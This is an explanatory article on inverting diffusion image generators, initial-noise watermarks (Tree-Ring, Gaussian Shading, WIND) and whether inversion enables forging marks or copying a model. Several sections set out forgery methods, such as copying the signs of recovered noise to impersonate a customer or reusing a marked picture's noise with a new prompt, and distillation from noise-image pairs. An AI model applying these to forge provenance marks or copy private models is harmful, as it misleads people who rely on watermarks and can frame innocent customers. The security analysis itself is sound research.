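# Can running a diffusion model backwards expose its weights or let others copy it?

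## What does it mean to run a diffusion model backwards?

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Running the model backwards, called inversion, means starting from a finished picture and estimating the random numbers that would produce it. Image editors use inversion to change part of a picture while keeping the rest, and some watermarking schemes use it to read a mark that the generator placed in the random numbers. Standard inversion needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Many companies keep those weights secret and let customers use the model only through a service. This raises the questions of whether outsiders can invert a private model's images anyway, and whether images or inversions reveal enough to copy the model.

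### From noise to picture

Most current diffusion models work on compressed images rather than directly on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into the compressed space of an autoencoder because training on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which shrinks an image to a smaller array called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. In SDXL, a widely used public model, the latent of a 1024 × 1024 image holds 65,536 numbers, while the image itself holds about three million colour values.

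To make an image, a computer expands a seed, one short number, into the initial noise, an array of the latent's shape. Each entry is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers. The denoising network then takes in the noisy array, the encoded prompt and the current step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise in the array. A sampler, a fixed formula with nothing learned in it, uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner array. The network and sampler repeat this for tens of steps, or as few as four in models built for speed, and the decoder turns the last array into a picture.

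The network learns its task from examples that developers spoil on purpose. They take a clean latent $z_0$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, and train the network to predict $\epsilon$ from the mixture:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step number, from 0 (clean) to $T$ (pure noise). The number $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule and sets how much of the mixture is image. It equals 1 at $t=0$ and falls almost to 0 at $t=T$.

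### The step and its reversal

Early samplers added fresh random noise at every step, so one initial noise could lead to many different pictures and there was no single path to retrace. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed that extra randomness. Their sampler, DDIM, always produces the same picture from the same initial noise, provided the weights, prompt and settings stay the same. Write $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ for the network's noise estimate, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the encoded prompt. One DDIM step is then

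$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The left-hand formula subtracts the estimated noise to get a guess $\hat z_0$ at the finished latent. The right-hand formula adds back slightly less noise than was removed.

Inversion starts by passing the picture through the encoder to get $z_0$. It then applies the same formula with the step number going up:

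$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

After $T$ such steps the result is $\hat z_T$, an estimate of the initial noise $z_T$.

The formula gives only an estimate of $z_{t+1}$. The generator made $z_t$ by running the network on $z_{t+1}$, so an exact reversal would need $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t+1},t+1,c)$ both in the last term and inside $\hat z_0$. But $z_{t+1}$ is unknown, so DDIM inversion runs the network on $z_t$ instead and assumes that the output would be about the same. The two outputs are nearly the same when the steps are very small.

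Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, by inverting each photograph and then regenerating it from the resulting noise. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of the rebuilt photographs was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 500. With enough steps, then, the process closely reproduces the original photograph. The test cannot show that inversion recovers the noise an image was generated from, because these were real photographs that no model had generated.

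That distinction matters a good deal. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated pictures from noise they had kept, inverted the pictures, and compared both the noise and the rebuilt picture with the originals. They used three public models that work directly on pixels and take no prompt, with 50 steps. They tested plain DDIM inversion and methods that deal with the circularity directly. One such method, AIDI, feeds each estimate of the noisier array back into the network to compute a better one, and repeats until the value settles (a fixed-point iteration). Their own hybrid solves the first inversion step by a long numerical search and then continues with the fixed-point method. The figures below are mean squared errors. For the noise, guessing all zeros would give an error of about 1.

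| Method | Faces: noise | Faces: rebuilt picture | Bedrooms: noise | Bedrooms: rebuilt picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| AIDI | 0.88 | 0.00002 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |
| Hybrid | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

On faces, AIDI rebuilt the picture almost perfectly from noise that was barely closer to the original noise than an all-zero guess. So quite different noise arrays can lead to nearly the same picture, and a good reconstruction is weak evidence that anyone has recovered the original noise. The hybrid recovered the noise much more accurately but took 76 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for DDIM inversion.

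### Where the errors come from

Most of the error occurs early in the inversion, while the array is still nearly a clean picture. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) measured each step's error separately by starting the step from the exact array that the generator had passed through. Across 4,000 images and 50 steps, the error in smooth areas such as sky or a plain wall built up mostly within the first tenth of the inversion. Zeng and colleagues saw the same weakness in the first steps, even when the inversion used 1,000 steps.

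The recovered noise therefore keeps a faint imprint of the picture. Staniszewski and colleagues looked for correlations between entries within small patches, where true noise should have almost none. For SDXL, the average of the 20 strongest correlations was 0.036 in the true noise and 0.155 in the recovered noise. For DeepFloyd IF, a model that works on pixels, the average in the recovered noise reached 0.498.

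Several things make matters worse in practice:

- Fast models take few, large steps, and the assumption that neighbouring arrays give similar network outputs then fails badly, according to *Task-Oriented Diffusion Inversion for High-Fidelity Text-based Editing* (2024).
- Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance: they run the network with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference. In the analysis in *EDICT* (2022), the assumption is largely accurate for models without a prompt, but the guidance term changes inconsistently from step to step.
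- Whoever finds a picture online usually does not know its prompt, the guidance strength or the number of steps, and so has to run the network with an empty prompt and guessed settings.
- The encoder does not exactly undo the decoder. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, note that merely encoding and decoding a real image with common autoencoders distorts it noticeably.

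The missing prompt hardly matters for some purposes, though it looks like the most serious of these problems. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark detector designed to work without the prompt, the guidance strength or the step count, and reports that inversion is good enough for it. Detecting a watermark is easier than recovering a picture to edit, because the detector looks for one known pattern spread over many entries. That pattern can still be detectable when each entry has a large error.

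### Samplers that reverse exactly

The approximation is a property of the sampler, and a different sampler can avoid it. EDICT does so with a pair of coupled arrays, and *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) gives another construction. The idea is easiest to see in O-BELM, the sampler that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images*, adopt. Leaving out the prompt, its step is

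$$z_{i-1}=a_i\,z_{i+1}+b_i\,z_i+d_i\,\epsilon_\theta(z_i,i)$$

where $a_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed coefficients. Each new array depends on the two before it, but the network sees only the middle one. Anyone who holds $z_{i-1}$ and $z_i$ can therefore run the network on $z_i$, exactly as the generator did, and solve for $z_{i+1}$ by ordinary algebra. The circle is gone.

The reversal is exact only if the owner generated the picture with this sampler. It must also start from two neighbouring arrays, and a published picture supplies at most one. Like any other exact inversion, it needs the correct weights.

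### Flow-matching models

Many newer generators use flow matching. The network in such a model predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, meaning the direction and speed at which the array should move between image and noise. With time $s$ running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise) and a step of length $h$, the simplest way to generate and to invert is

$$z_{s-h}=z_s-h\,v_\theta(z_s,s,c),\qquad z_{s+h}=z_s+h\,v_\theta(z_s,s,c)$$

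The gap is the same as before, since an exact reversal would need the velocity at $z_{s+h}$. If the path from noise to image were straight and its speed constant, the two velocities would be equal and the reversal would be exact, but real paths bend. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) treats diffusion and flow models with one general formula, which is exact only for infinitely small steps, and the size of the error depends on what the developers trained the network to predict. Staniszewski and colleagues also found the correlated, too-smooth noise in flow-matching models.

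### Which generators of 2026 have an initial noise?

Other kinds of image generator may have no starting noise to recover. An autoregressive generator builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones and making a new random choice each time, so no single array of noise determines the whole picture.

Outsiders do not know which design the most popular systems use. OpenAI's GPT Image models hold the first four places in a late November 2026 ranking reproduced in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to specify whether Images 2.0 uses a diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid approach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data, safety filters and provenance marks, but not the architecture.

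Microsoft is more open. Its MAI-Image-2.7 ranks fifth and MAI-Image-2.6 seventh. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes version 2.6 as a diffusion-based model with 20 billion parameters, trained with a flow-matching loss, that turns random noise into an image. Customers can use it only through Microsoft's products and services. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft has also publicly released the weights of a smaller flow model with four billion parameters and its own autoencoder. So some private models near the top of the market start from random noise, and there are recent public models of the same general kind.

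### What an outsider has, and what an outsider might gain

How much an outsider can learn about a private model depends on what the owner releases. It helps to distinguish four levels of access.

1. Images only. The outsider collects pictures that the service made, either from the web or as a paying customer. A customer at least knows the prompts. The attackers whom Müller and colleagues study need very little at this level: one watermarked picture, together with an unrelated public model.
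2. Images with known seeds. Some services let users set the seed. If the outsider also knows how the service expands a seed into noise, every picture comes with its exact initial noise, and no inversion is necessary.
3. A detector or inversion service. A detector tells the user whether a picture carries the owner's watermark, perhaps with a score. An inversion service would hand over the estimated noise array itself, which is far more informative.
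4. The weights. The outsider can run the model in both directions without limit. Zhang and colleagues start from this case, in which every parameter is public.

The possible gains also vary widely. The smallest is an estimate of one image's initial noise, which for SDXL is 65,536 numbers. A larger gain is a functional copy, a separately trained model that behaves like the original whatever its weights are. The largest is weight extraction, the recovery of the actual weights or an exactly equivalent set, which for a model of MAI-Image-2.6's size means about 20 billion numbers. Equivalent sets exist because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any output.

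Someone with a diffusion model's weights can also copy its function and recover the noise behind its pictures. But being able to do one of those things doesn't necessarily give someone the weights or the other ability. The noise behind one picture shows only what the model does with one input. Even a very good functional copy may not be able to recover the noise behind the original's pictures, because two models can produce the same range of pictures for a prompt but match noise to pictures differently.

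## Which protections assume that outsiders cannot invert the model?

Initial-noise watermarks depend most directly on the assumption that outsiders cannot invert a private model. The owner writes a mark into the noise from which the picture is generated, then reads it back by inversion. The mark shapes the whole picture and tends to survive compression, blurring and similar edits much better than older watermarks, which alter the finished picture. Three well-known designs, Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WIND, all require the model's weights to read the mark, and each adds another secret that protects something different.

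### Tree-Ring: rings in the noise's frequencies

Wen and colleagues put Tree-Ring's mark in the Fourier transform of the initial noise, which rewrites the noise as a sum of waves. Each number in the transform gives the strength and position of one wave. Numbers for longer waves are closer to the centre, so those for waves of equal length form a ring around it.

To write the mark, the owner draws random noise, computes its Fourier transform, and replaces the numbers inside a small central circle with a fixed pattern called the key. In the version that did best on average, the key is a set of concentric rings, each with a single value drawn from a bell curve. The owner then transforms the result back into noise and generates the picture from it as usual. The rings protect the mark against rotation because turning a picture also turns its waves, which moves numbers around each ring without changing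 the ring's value.

To read the mark, the owner inverts the picture with an empty prompt, takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise $\hat z_T$, and computes its average distance from the key:

$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left|k_i-\mathcal F(\hat z_T)_i\right|$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions inside the circle, $k_i$ is the key's value at position $i$, and $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform. The picture counts as marked if $d$ falls below a threshold.

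Owners can set that threshold by testing marked and unmarked pictures, or by calculating how often chance would produce so small a distance. The calculation is unreliable because it treats the noise recovered from an unmarked picture as independent draws from a bell curve. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies two errors here. The Fourier transform of this noise is mirror-symmetric, so many of its numbers repeat others, and noise recovered from real photographs doesn't follow the assumed distribution.

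Wen and colleagues set the detection threshold to give false alarms on 1% of unmarked pictures. At that threshold, they detected every unaltered marked picture, and an average of 69% across unaltered pictures and six kinds of edits, including rotation and heavy compression. The mark shows only that a picture came from the model, and Wen and colleagues left open whether every user could have a separate key. Arabi, Feuer and colleagues later tried this in *Hidden in the Noise* (2024). Their detector picked the right key for 79% of unaltered pictures when there were 32 keys, and for 20% when there were 2,048.

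In Tree-Ring's threat model, the owner offers a diffusion model through a service and keeps the key, the watermarking algorithm and the weights secret. The attacker uses the service to generate a picture, edits it to destroy the mark and then claims it as her own. The threat model does not include forgery, in which someone puts the owner's mark on a picture the owner never made.

Wen and colleagues call the mark "by design only verifiable by the model owner", because inversion needs the model's parameters. They count this as an advantage. Without the weights, attackers cannot calculate which changes would best destroy the mark, or even check whether their edits have worked. But everyone else must also go through the owner to check a picture.

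### Gaussian Shading: an encrypted message in the noise

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark designed to carry a message without changing the statistics of the noise. Müller and colleagues explain that the message can be a user's ID, so the model's owner can trace a picture to a customer.

The standard message has 256 bits, and the Stable Diffusion models in the tests start from 16,384 random numbers. The owner copies the message 64 times, which gives one bit for each number, and encrypts the result with ChaCha20. This standard cipher expands a short secret key into a long stream of random-looking bits and flips a message bit wherever the stream has a 1. Each starting number is then drawn at random from the half of the bell curve below zero if its encrypted bit is 0, or from the half above zero if the bit is 1.

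The general version stores $l$ bits in each number. It cuts the bell curve into $2^l$ slices of equal probability, and the encrypted bits, read as a whole number $i$, select the slice:

$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2^l}\right),\qquad i=\left\lfloor 2^l\,\Phi(\hat z)\right\rfloor$$

The owner writes the mark with the left-hand formula and reads it with the right-hand one. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve below $z$, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\hat z$ is the value that inversion recovers. After reading the slices, the owner decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the copies of each message bit.

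Rough inversion is good enough to recover the message. Suppose the message bit is 1, it is copied three times, and the cipher stream is 0, 1, 1. The encrypted bits are then 1, 0, 0, and the owner might draw 0.4, −1.1 and −0.3. If inversion returns 0.7, −0.6 and 0.2, every value is wrong, but only the third has changed sign. Decryption gives 1, 1, 0, and the majority vote is still 1. With 64 copies, and without using the prompt, Yang and colleagues recovered 99.99% of message bits from unaltered pictures and about 97% on average after nine kinds of distortion.

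The encryption keeps the marked noise looking ordinary. Without it, a message made mostly of zeros would push most of the numbers below zero and could change the pictures. Yang and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, provided that ChaCha20 is secure. Anyone who had such a test could also tell ChaCha20's output from true randomness, by feeding a stream of bits into the generator and applying the test to the resulting picture.

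The proof has a practical drawback. The original scheme needs a new stream key for every picture, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Gaussian Shading++*, 2025), so an owner faced with an unknown picture has to work out which key to try. If the owner reuses one key with one message, each number in the starting noise always comes from the same half of the bell curve. Gesny and Giboulot (*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, 2026) warn that a user with a fixed key and message could by bad luck be stuck with noise that makes poor pictures.

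Gaussian Shading depends on keeping two things secret, the stream key and the weights. Its threat model includes a thief who claims other people's pictures and a malicious customer who edits pictures to avoid being traced. Yang and colleagues assume that the model is not publicly accessible and that only its operator can verify the watermark. They warn that someone with the weights could invert an innocent customer's picture and generate something harmful from the recovered noise, which the detector would then trace to that customer. They conclude that "protecting the model from leakage is crucial for operators".

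### WIND: noise from a secret salt, found by search

WIND, the scheme in *Hidden in the Noise*, stores no message. The whole noise array acts as an identifier, and the owner can recreate any array ever used. The scheme relies on a salt, which is a long random string that the owner keeps secret, and on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. To generate a picture, the owner:

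1. picks an index $i$ at random from $N$ possibilities;
2. hashes the index together with the salt $s$ to get a seed, $\mathrm{hash}(i,s)$;
3. expands the seed into the initial noise $z_i$;
4. adds a ring-like Fourier pattern that encodes a group number, the remainder when $i$ is divided by the number of groups $M$;
5. runs the model on the result.

To check a picture, the owner inverts it with the private weights to recover its noise, then finds the group pattern that fits best. The owner recreates every noise array in that group from the salt and compares each with the recovered noise. A close enough match means the picture is marked and gives its index. This works because long random arrays almost never resemble each other by chance.

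The groups only speed up the search. With 100,000 arrays and 2,048 groups, the owner compares about 49 arrays instead of all of them. But the group pattern is fragile, and Arabi and colleagues describe it as open to both removal and forgery. After cropping and rescaling, searching within one group identified the right noise for only 6% of pictures, while a version that falls back on searching all the arrays identified it for 93%.

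Arabi and colleagues chose many different arrays because of an earlier attack on repeated marks. If many pictures share a pattern, an attacker can estimate it without inverting anything, by averaging those pictures and subtracting the average of unmarked ones. WIND protects its arrays from this attack as long as the owner makes fewer than $N$ pictures and uses each array once. The group patterns do repeat, which is one reason they cannot serve as the real mark.

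In WIND's threat model, the attacker generates one or more pictures through the service and tries to remove the watermark or forge it by transferring it to unrelated pictures. The salt and the weights are secret, and only the owner can run the detector. Arabi and colleagues write that the scheme's robustness depends largely on "the inability of an attacker to invert a model", and that they have confirmed this only for some attacks. They defend the assumption by arguing that inverting the model may be nearly equivalent to stealing it, but list the lack of a precise mathematical basis for this argument as a limitation.

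### What WIND's theorem proves

WIND also comes with a formal guarantee, Theorem 4.1. Suppose that the hash function is unbroken and that the salt $s$ is long, random and secret. An attacker may know one picture's group number, its index $i$, its exact initial noise $z_i$ and even its seed $\mathrm{hash}(i,s)$. The theorem states that this attacker still cannot

1. recover the salt $s$, or
2. generate the valid noise $z_j$ for any other index $j\neq i$.

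For the first part, Arabi and colleagues rely on the difficulty of working back from a hash value to its input, and for the second, on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash value. The second argument shows only that it is infeasible to find two indices that share a seed, but the claim is that someone who knows the seed for $i$ cannot predict the seed for $j$. Cryptographers commonly assume that a good hash function with a secret input has this stronger property, so the conclusion is reasonable even though the written proof doesn't fully establish it.

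The more serious limit is that the theorem concerns only calculating one noise array from another. An attacker who can invert the model accurately doesn't need to do this, because they can recover $z_i$ from any picture the service produces and use it with a new prompt. When the owner inverts the forged picture, the recovered noise matches $z_i$, and the detector accepts the picture. This works without learning the secret salt or breaking the hash function.

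Arabi and colleagues state that the theorem does not settle this case, and they rely on an experiment in which an attacker without the private weights failed. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, overstates the result when it credits the theorem with "unforgeable key-based security". The theorem supports only the claim that one compromised noise array does not reveal the others.

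Owners can partly protect themselves by storing the prompts and seeds they have used. Arabi and colleagues suggest this for dealing with harmful edits of genuine pictures, but the records would also help against forgeries that reuse noise, because the stored prompt would usually not match the forged picture.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers' standard test for such designs is Kerckhoffs's principle, the second of six principles for military ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. It holds that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public. Kerckhoffs's third principle requires keys that are easy to communicate, remember and change. Petitcolas draws a general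 rule from these two principles, that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

Watermarks often depend on outsiders not having the detector. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, explains that access to the detector gives outsiders information that helps them remove or forge the mark. Some researchers therefore prefer to keep the detector private and use no key. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, describes their argument that outsiders cannot run a detector they don't have, and that the owner does not have to create, distribute, store or change keys. The paper objects that such a scheme fails once the detector leaks, and that even without a leak, attackers may learn to imitate the detector by querying it repeatedly.

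Gesny and Giboulot apply the principle strictly to initial-noise watermarks. Their attacker is a customer who knows everything about the system except the key, so she can recover the initial noise behind any picture. She has a few of another customer's pictures and wants to impersonate that customer. Against Gaussian Shading, she needs only one picture. She can't decrypt the message, but she can read its encrypted bits from the signs of the recovered noise values. She then draws fresh noise with the same signs and generates whatever she likes from it. This works because the detector checks only that the right encrypted bits are present.

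Similar reasoning applies to the other two schemes. The table shows what remains if the weights leak but the other secret does not.

| Scheme | Secret besides the weights | Still protected | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Values of the rings | Very little | The rings themselves, which recur in the noise of every marked picture |
| Gaussian Shading | Stream key | The content of the message | The encrypted bits, which an attacker can copy |
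| WIND | Salt | Noise behind pictures the attacker has not seen | Noise behind any picture the attacker has seen |

So the small secrets help, but protection against forgery depends mainly on keeping the weights secret. Gaussian Shading++ shows how hard it is to prevent forgery without that secrecy. To let third parties verify marks, Yang and colleagues make inversion and the scheme's other keys public, and add a digital signature that only the owner can produce. An attacker cannot sign a new message but can copy noise that already carries a signature. The scheme therefore relies on forgery damaging enough bits to invalidate the signature, and Yang and colleagues claim only a certain degree of resistance.

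### Can secret weights serve as a key?

The weights make a poor second key for these schemes in several ways, even though the owner keeps them secret and Kerckhoffs's principle allows secret keys.

A diffusion model's weights are much larger than a cryptographic key. A ChaCha20 key has 32 bytes, whereas the 20 billion weights of Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 would fill about 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. Their size makes the weights impossible to guess and slower to steal, but it also prevents the owner from locking them away in a small, specially protected device, as is common with signing keys. The service uses the weights for every request, so they have to be on every machine that generates pictures. A salt or stream key is also in constant use, but cryptographers design hash functions and ciphers so that their outputs reveal nothing useful about the secret. Developers train a denoising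 network to make good pictures, and nothing in that training hides the weights.

Unlike a cryptographic key, which an owner draws at random, a model's weights are often similar to those of other models, because developers build new models from older ones or release several versions of the same model. In their own test, Arabi and colleagues protected Stable Diffusion 2.1 and gave the attacker another version of Stable Diffusion 2, the most similar model available. One wrong bit in a cipher key makes decryption useless, but inversion with slightly different weights may still give a rough estimate of the noise, which the detectors are designed to accept.

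Finally, weights are hard to replace. An owner who suspects that a salt has leaked can choose a new one in seconds and use it for later pictures. If the weights leak, the owner has to train a substantially different model to have a secret again, and customers may notice that their prompts give different results. Whoever has the old weights can also keep inverting the old pictures still in circulation. The owner must either stop accepting the old marks, including genuine ones, or keep accepting marks that someone else can forge.

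## Is inverting a model as hard as copying it?

Arabi and colleagues argue that WIND resists forgery because "accurately inverting the model is as difficult as copying the forward process", meaning the process that generates pictures. If that is right, only someone who has already stolen the model can forge WIND's watermark. The comparison is reasonable for an exact inverse that works on every picture, but a forger can succeed with one that is much less accurate and works on fewer pictures.

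### The argument at its strongest

A DDIM step uses the same network in both directions, and the rest of the formula is public. So an attacker who can run the private network to invert pictures can also generate new pictures with it.

Arabi and colleagues conclude that such an attacker has compromised the model itself, not only its watermark. The attacker can make unmarked pictures, which defeats much of the purpose of watermarking, and being able to forge the watermark as well adds little to the owner's loss. They consider a watermark secure enough for almost all uses if forging it is as hard as stealing the model.

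That last step is debatable. Stealing a model mainly hurts its owner, while a forged mark can also hurt other people, such as a customer who is wrongly blamed for a harmful picture because of a match from Gaussian Shading's detector. The bigger problem is the word "accurately", because Arabi and colleagues concede that approximate inversion might be easier than stealing the model, though they still think it is hard. They also concede that someone might forge the noise without inverting the model at all.

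### An exact inverse determines the generator

Once the prompt, sampler and settings are fixed, a model is a function $G$ that turns a noise array $z$ into a picture $x$. Suppose each picture comes from only one noise array, and a service returns the correct array for any picture. The service's answers then determine $G$, because $G(z)$ is the one picture for which the service returns $z$.

A toy generator makes this concrete. It turns two random numbers into a picture with two pixels by multiplying them by a secret matrix:

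$$x=Az,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker knows that the generator has this linear form but doesn't know $A$. She sends the inversion service the pictures $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and gets back $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. These answers are the columns of $A^{-1}$, and ordinary algebra then gives $A$:

$$A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

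She can now work out that the noise $(3,1)$ produces the picture $(7,4)$, although she has never seen the generator run. A linear generator with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs would take $n$ queries, so one with SDXL's latent size would take 65,536.

This shortcut works only if the generator is linear. Diffusion models are nonlinear, so a few inversions are not enough to calculate algebraically what all other noise arrays will produce. A complete inverse would still determine $G$ in principle, but finding $G(z)$ might mean trying pictures until the service returned $z$.

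That search can be infeasible even when each inversion takes little compute. For example, a generator could take the product of two large primes and output the primes. Anyone can invert it by multiplying, but there is no publicly known fast way to run it forwards on an ordinary computer. Diffusion models don't work like this, but if factoring is as hard as it seems, the example rules out a general proof that easy inversion makes copying easy.

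A text-to-image model also computes a different function for each prompt, so an exact inverse for the empty prompt would determine only what the model does with that prompt.

### Rough inversion is enough to read a mark

Watermark detectors work with rough estimates of the noise. In tests by Arabi and colleagues, the noise the owner recovered from unaltered pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.888 with the true noise. They describe 0.5 as a workable threshold for accepting a match.

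An estimate at that threshold is poor. If the true and estimated arrays have the same spread, the mean squared error between them is $2(1-c)$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. At $c=0.5$ the error is 1, which is no better than guessing all zeros. The estimate still identifies the right array because unrelated arrays of this length have similarities close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.008.

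Arabi and colleagues repeatedly added noise to the compressed form of marked pictures and rebuilt them. After 50 rounds the average similarity had fallen to 0.121, but their search still picked the right array out of 10,000 every time. They report this as evidence that the mark is hard to remove. But accepting such weak matches also makes forgery easier, and an owner who requires a similarity of 0.5 instead will miss genuine pictures that have been heavily edited.

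Gaussian Shading's majority vote also tolerates many errors. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a similarity of 0.5 would leave two thirds of the signs correct, which is enough for the vote to recover more than 99% of the message bits.

Experiments with the owner's weights confirm that reading a mark and reversing a model precisely are different tasks. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *FARI*, compared several inversion methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A single DDIM step, about the crudest inversion possible, recovered 99.87% of Gaussian Shading's message bits from unaltered pictures. On Tree-Ring, BELM, the family of exactly reversible samplers that includes O-BELM, detected 88% of unaltered marked pictures, while ordinary 50-step DDIM inversion detected all of them. The threshold was set for false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Yang, Fang and colleagues suggest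 that BELM's errors build up faster and that it is sensitive to a mismatch in guidance strength between generation and inversion.

An inverter can read watermarks well and still be useless for generating pictures. In *OSI*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a network called One-step Inversion to predict only the signs of the initial noise, which are all that Gaussian Shading's detector needs. A vast number of noise arrays share the same signs, so even perfect predictions would not show which array produces a given picture.

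All these inverters used or started from the private model's own weights. Their results show that a forger doesn't need much accuracy, but whether an outsider can reach even that accuracy depends on how well a different model can substitute for the private one.

### One picture reveals very little of the function

A forger who wants to reuse a mark needs the noise behind only one marked picture. In the toy example, that is like stopping after the first query. The attacker then knows that the noise $(1,-1)$ produces the picture $(1,0)$, but every matrix of the form

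$$\begin{pmatrix}a&a-1\\b&b\end{pmatrix}$$

fits this answer, for any $a$ and any $b$ other than 0. She has the noise she wanted and still can't run the generator on other inputs. A forger does need some model to turn the recovered noise into a new picture, but it may not have to be the private one.

Someone who knows the function completely may still not know the weights. If the owner of the toy generator stores $A$ as the product of two matrices, an attacker can work out $A$ from the two queries but not the two matrices, because infinitely many pairs have the same product. A thief who can reproduce every picture has little need for the original weights, so this does not count against Arabi and colleagues.

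Someone who can accurately invert any picture is in a much stronger position than someone who has inverted only one, because they can collect as many matching pairs of noise and picture as they like and use them as training data.

### Training a copy on noise-image pairs

Suppose an outsider has $N$ pairs $(z_i,x_i)$, where the noise $z_i$ produced the picture $x_i$. The outsider can train a new network $F$ to minimise

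$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(F(z_i),x_i\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two pictures. If this succeeds, $F$ turns noise into a picture in a single step. Swapping the roles of $z_i$ and $x_i$ trains an inverter instead. The pairs could come from an inversion service, or from an ordinary service that lets users set the seed. Training a generator this way requires a sampler like DDIM, which always makes the same picture from the same noise.

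Researchers developed this method to make diffusion models faster. It is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Berman, Naiman and colleagues (2025) call it offline distillation when the student learns from pairs prepared in advance and never queries the teacher again (*One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling*).

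Luhman and Luhman (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation in Iterative Generative Models for Improved Sampling Speed*, trained students to reproduce in one step what their teachers did in 50 or 100. They started each student from the teacher's weights, which an outsider would not have. Geng, Pokle and Kolter (2024), in *One-Step Diffusion Distillation via Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained a student without using the teacher's weights. It had a different design from the teacher and learned only from the teacher's noise-image pairs. The pairs took about four hours to generate on four GPUs and filled 29 gigabytes.

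The table compares these generators with the two trained inverters. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The FID figures are for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, and the inverter figures are for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Work | What the network learns | Pairs | Starting point | Result | Comparison |
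|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luhman and Luhman | Noise to picture | 1,024,000 | Teacher's weights | FID 9.36 | Teacher: 4.16 |
| Geng and colleagues | Noise to picture | 1,000,000 | New network | FID 6.91 | Teacher: 2.04 |
| Chen and colleagues | Picture to signs of the noise | About 72,000 | Original model's weights | 88.4% of signs correct | 50-step inversion: 85.6% |
| Yang, Fang and colleagues | Picture to noise | 4,000 | Original model's weights and a small trainable add-on | 98.2% of message bits correct after distortions | 50-step inversion: 97.6% |

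Geng and colleagues provide the best support here for the claim that accurate inversion leads to copying. A million correct pairs were enough to train a working generator without the teacher's weights. Doubling the pairs to two million improved the FID from 6.25 to 5.66 in a version that generates a chosen class of object.

The copies were clearly worse than the originals, though, and the models were small and took no text prompts. Geng and colleagues note that larger datasets would need far more computing power. When Luhman and Luhman tried 256 × 256 pictures of bedrooms and churches, their students got the layout and colours right but produced blurry textures. They attribute the blur to training the student to match the teacher pixel by pixel.

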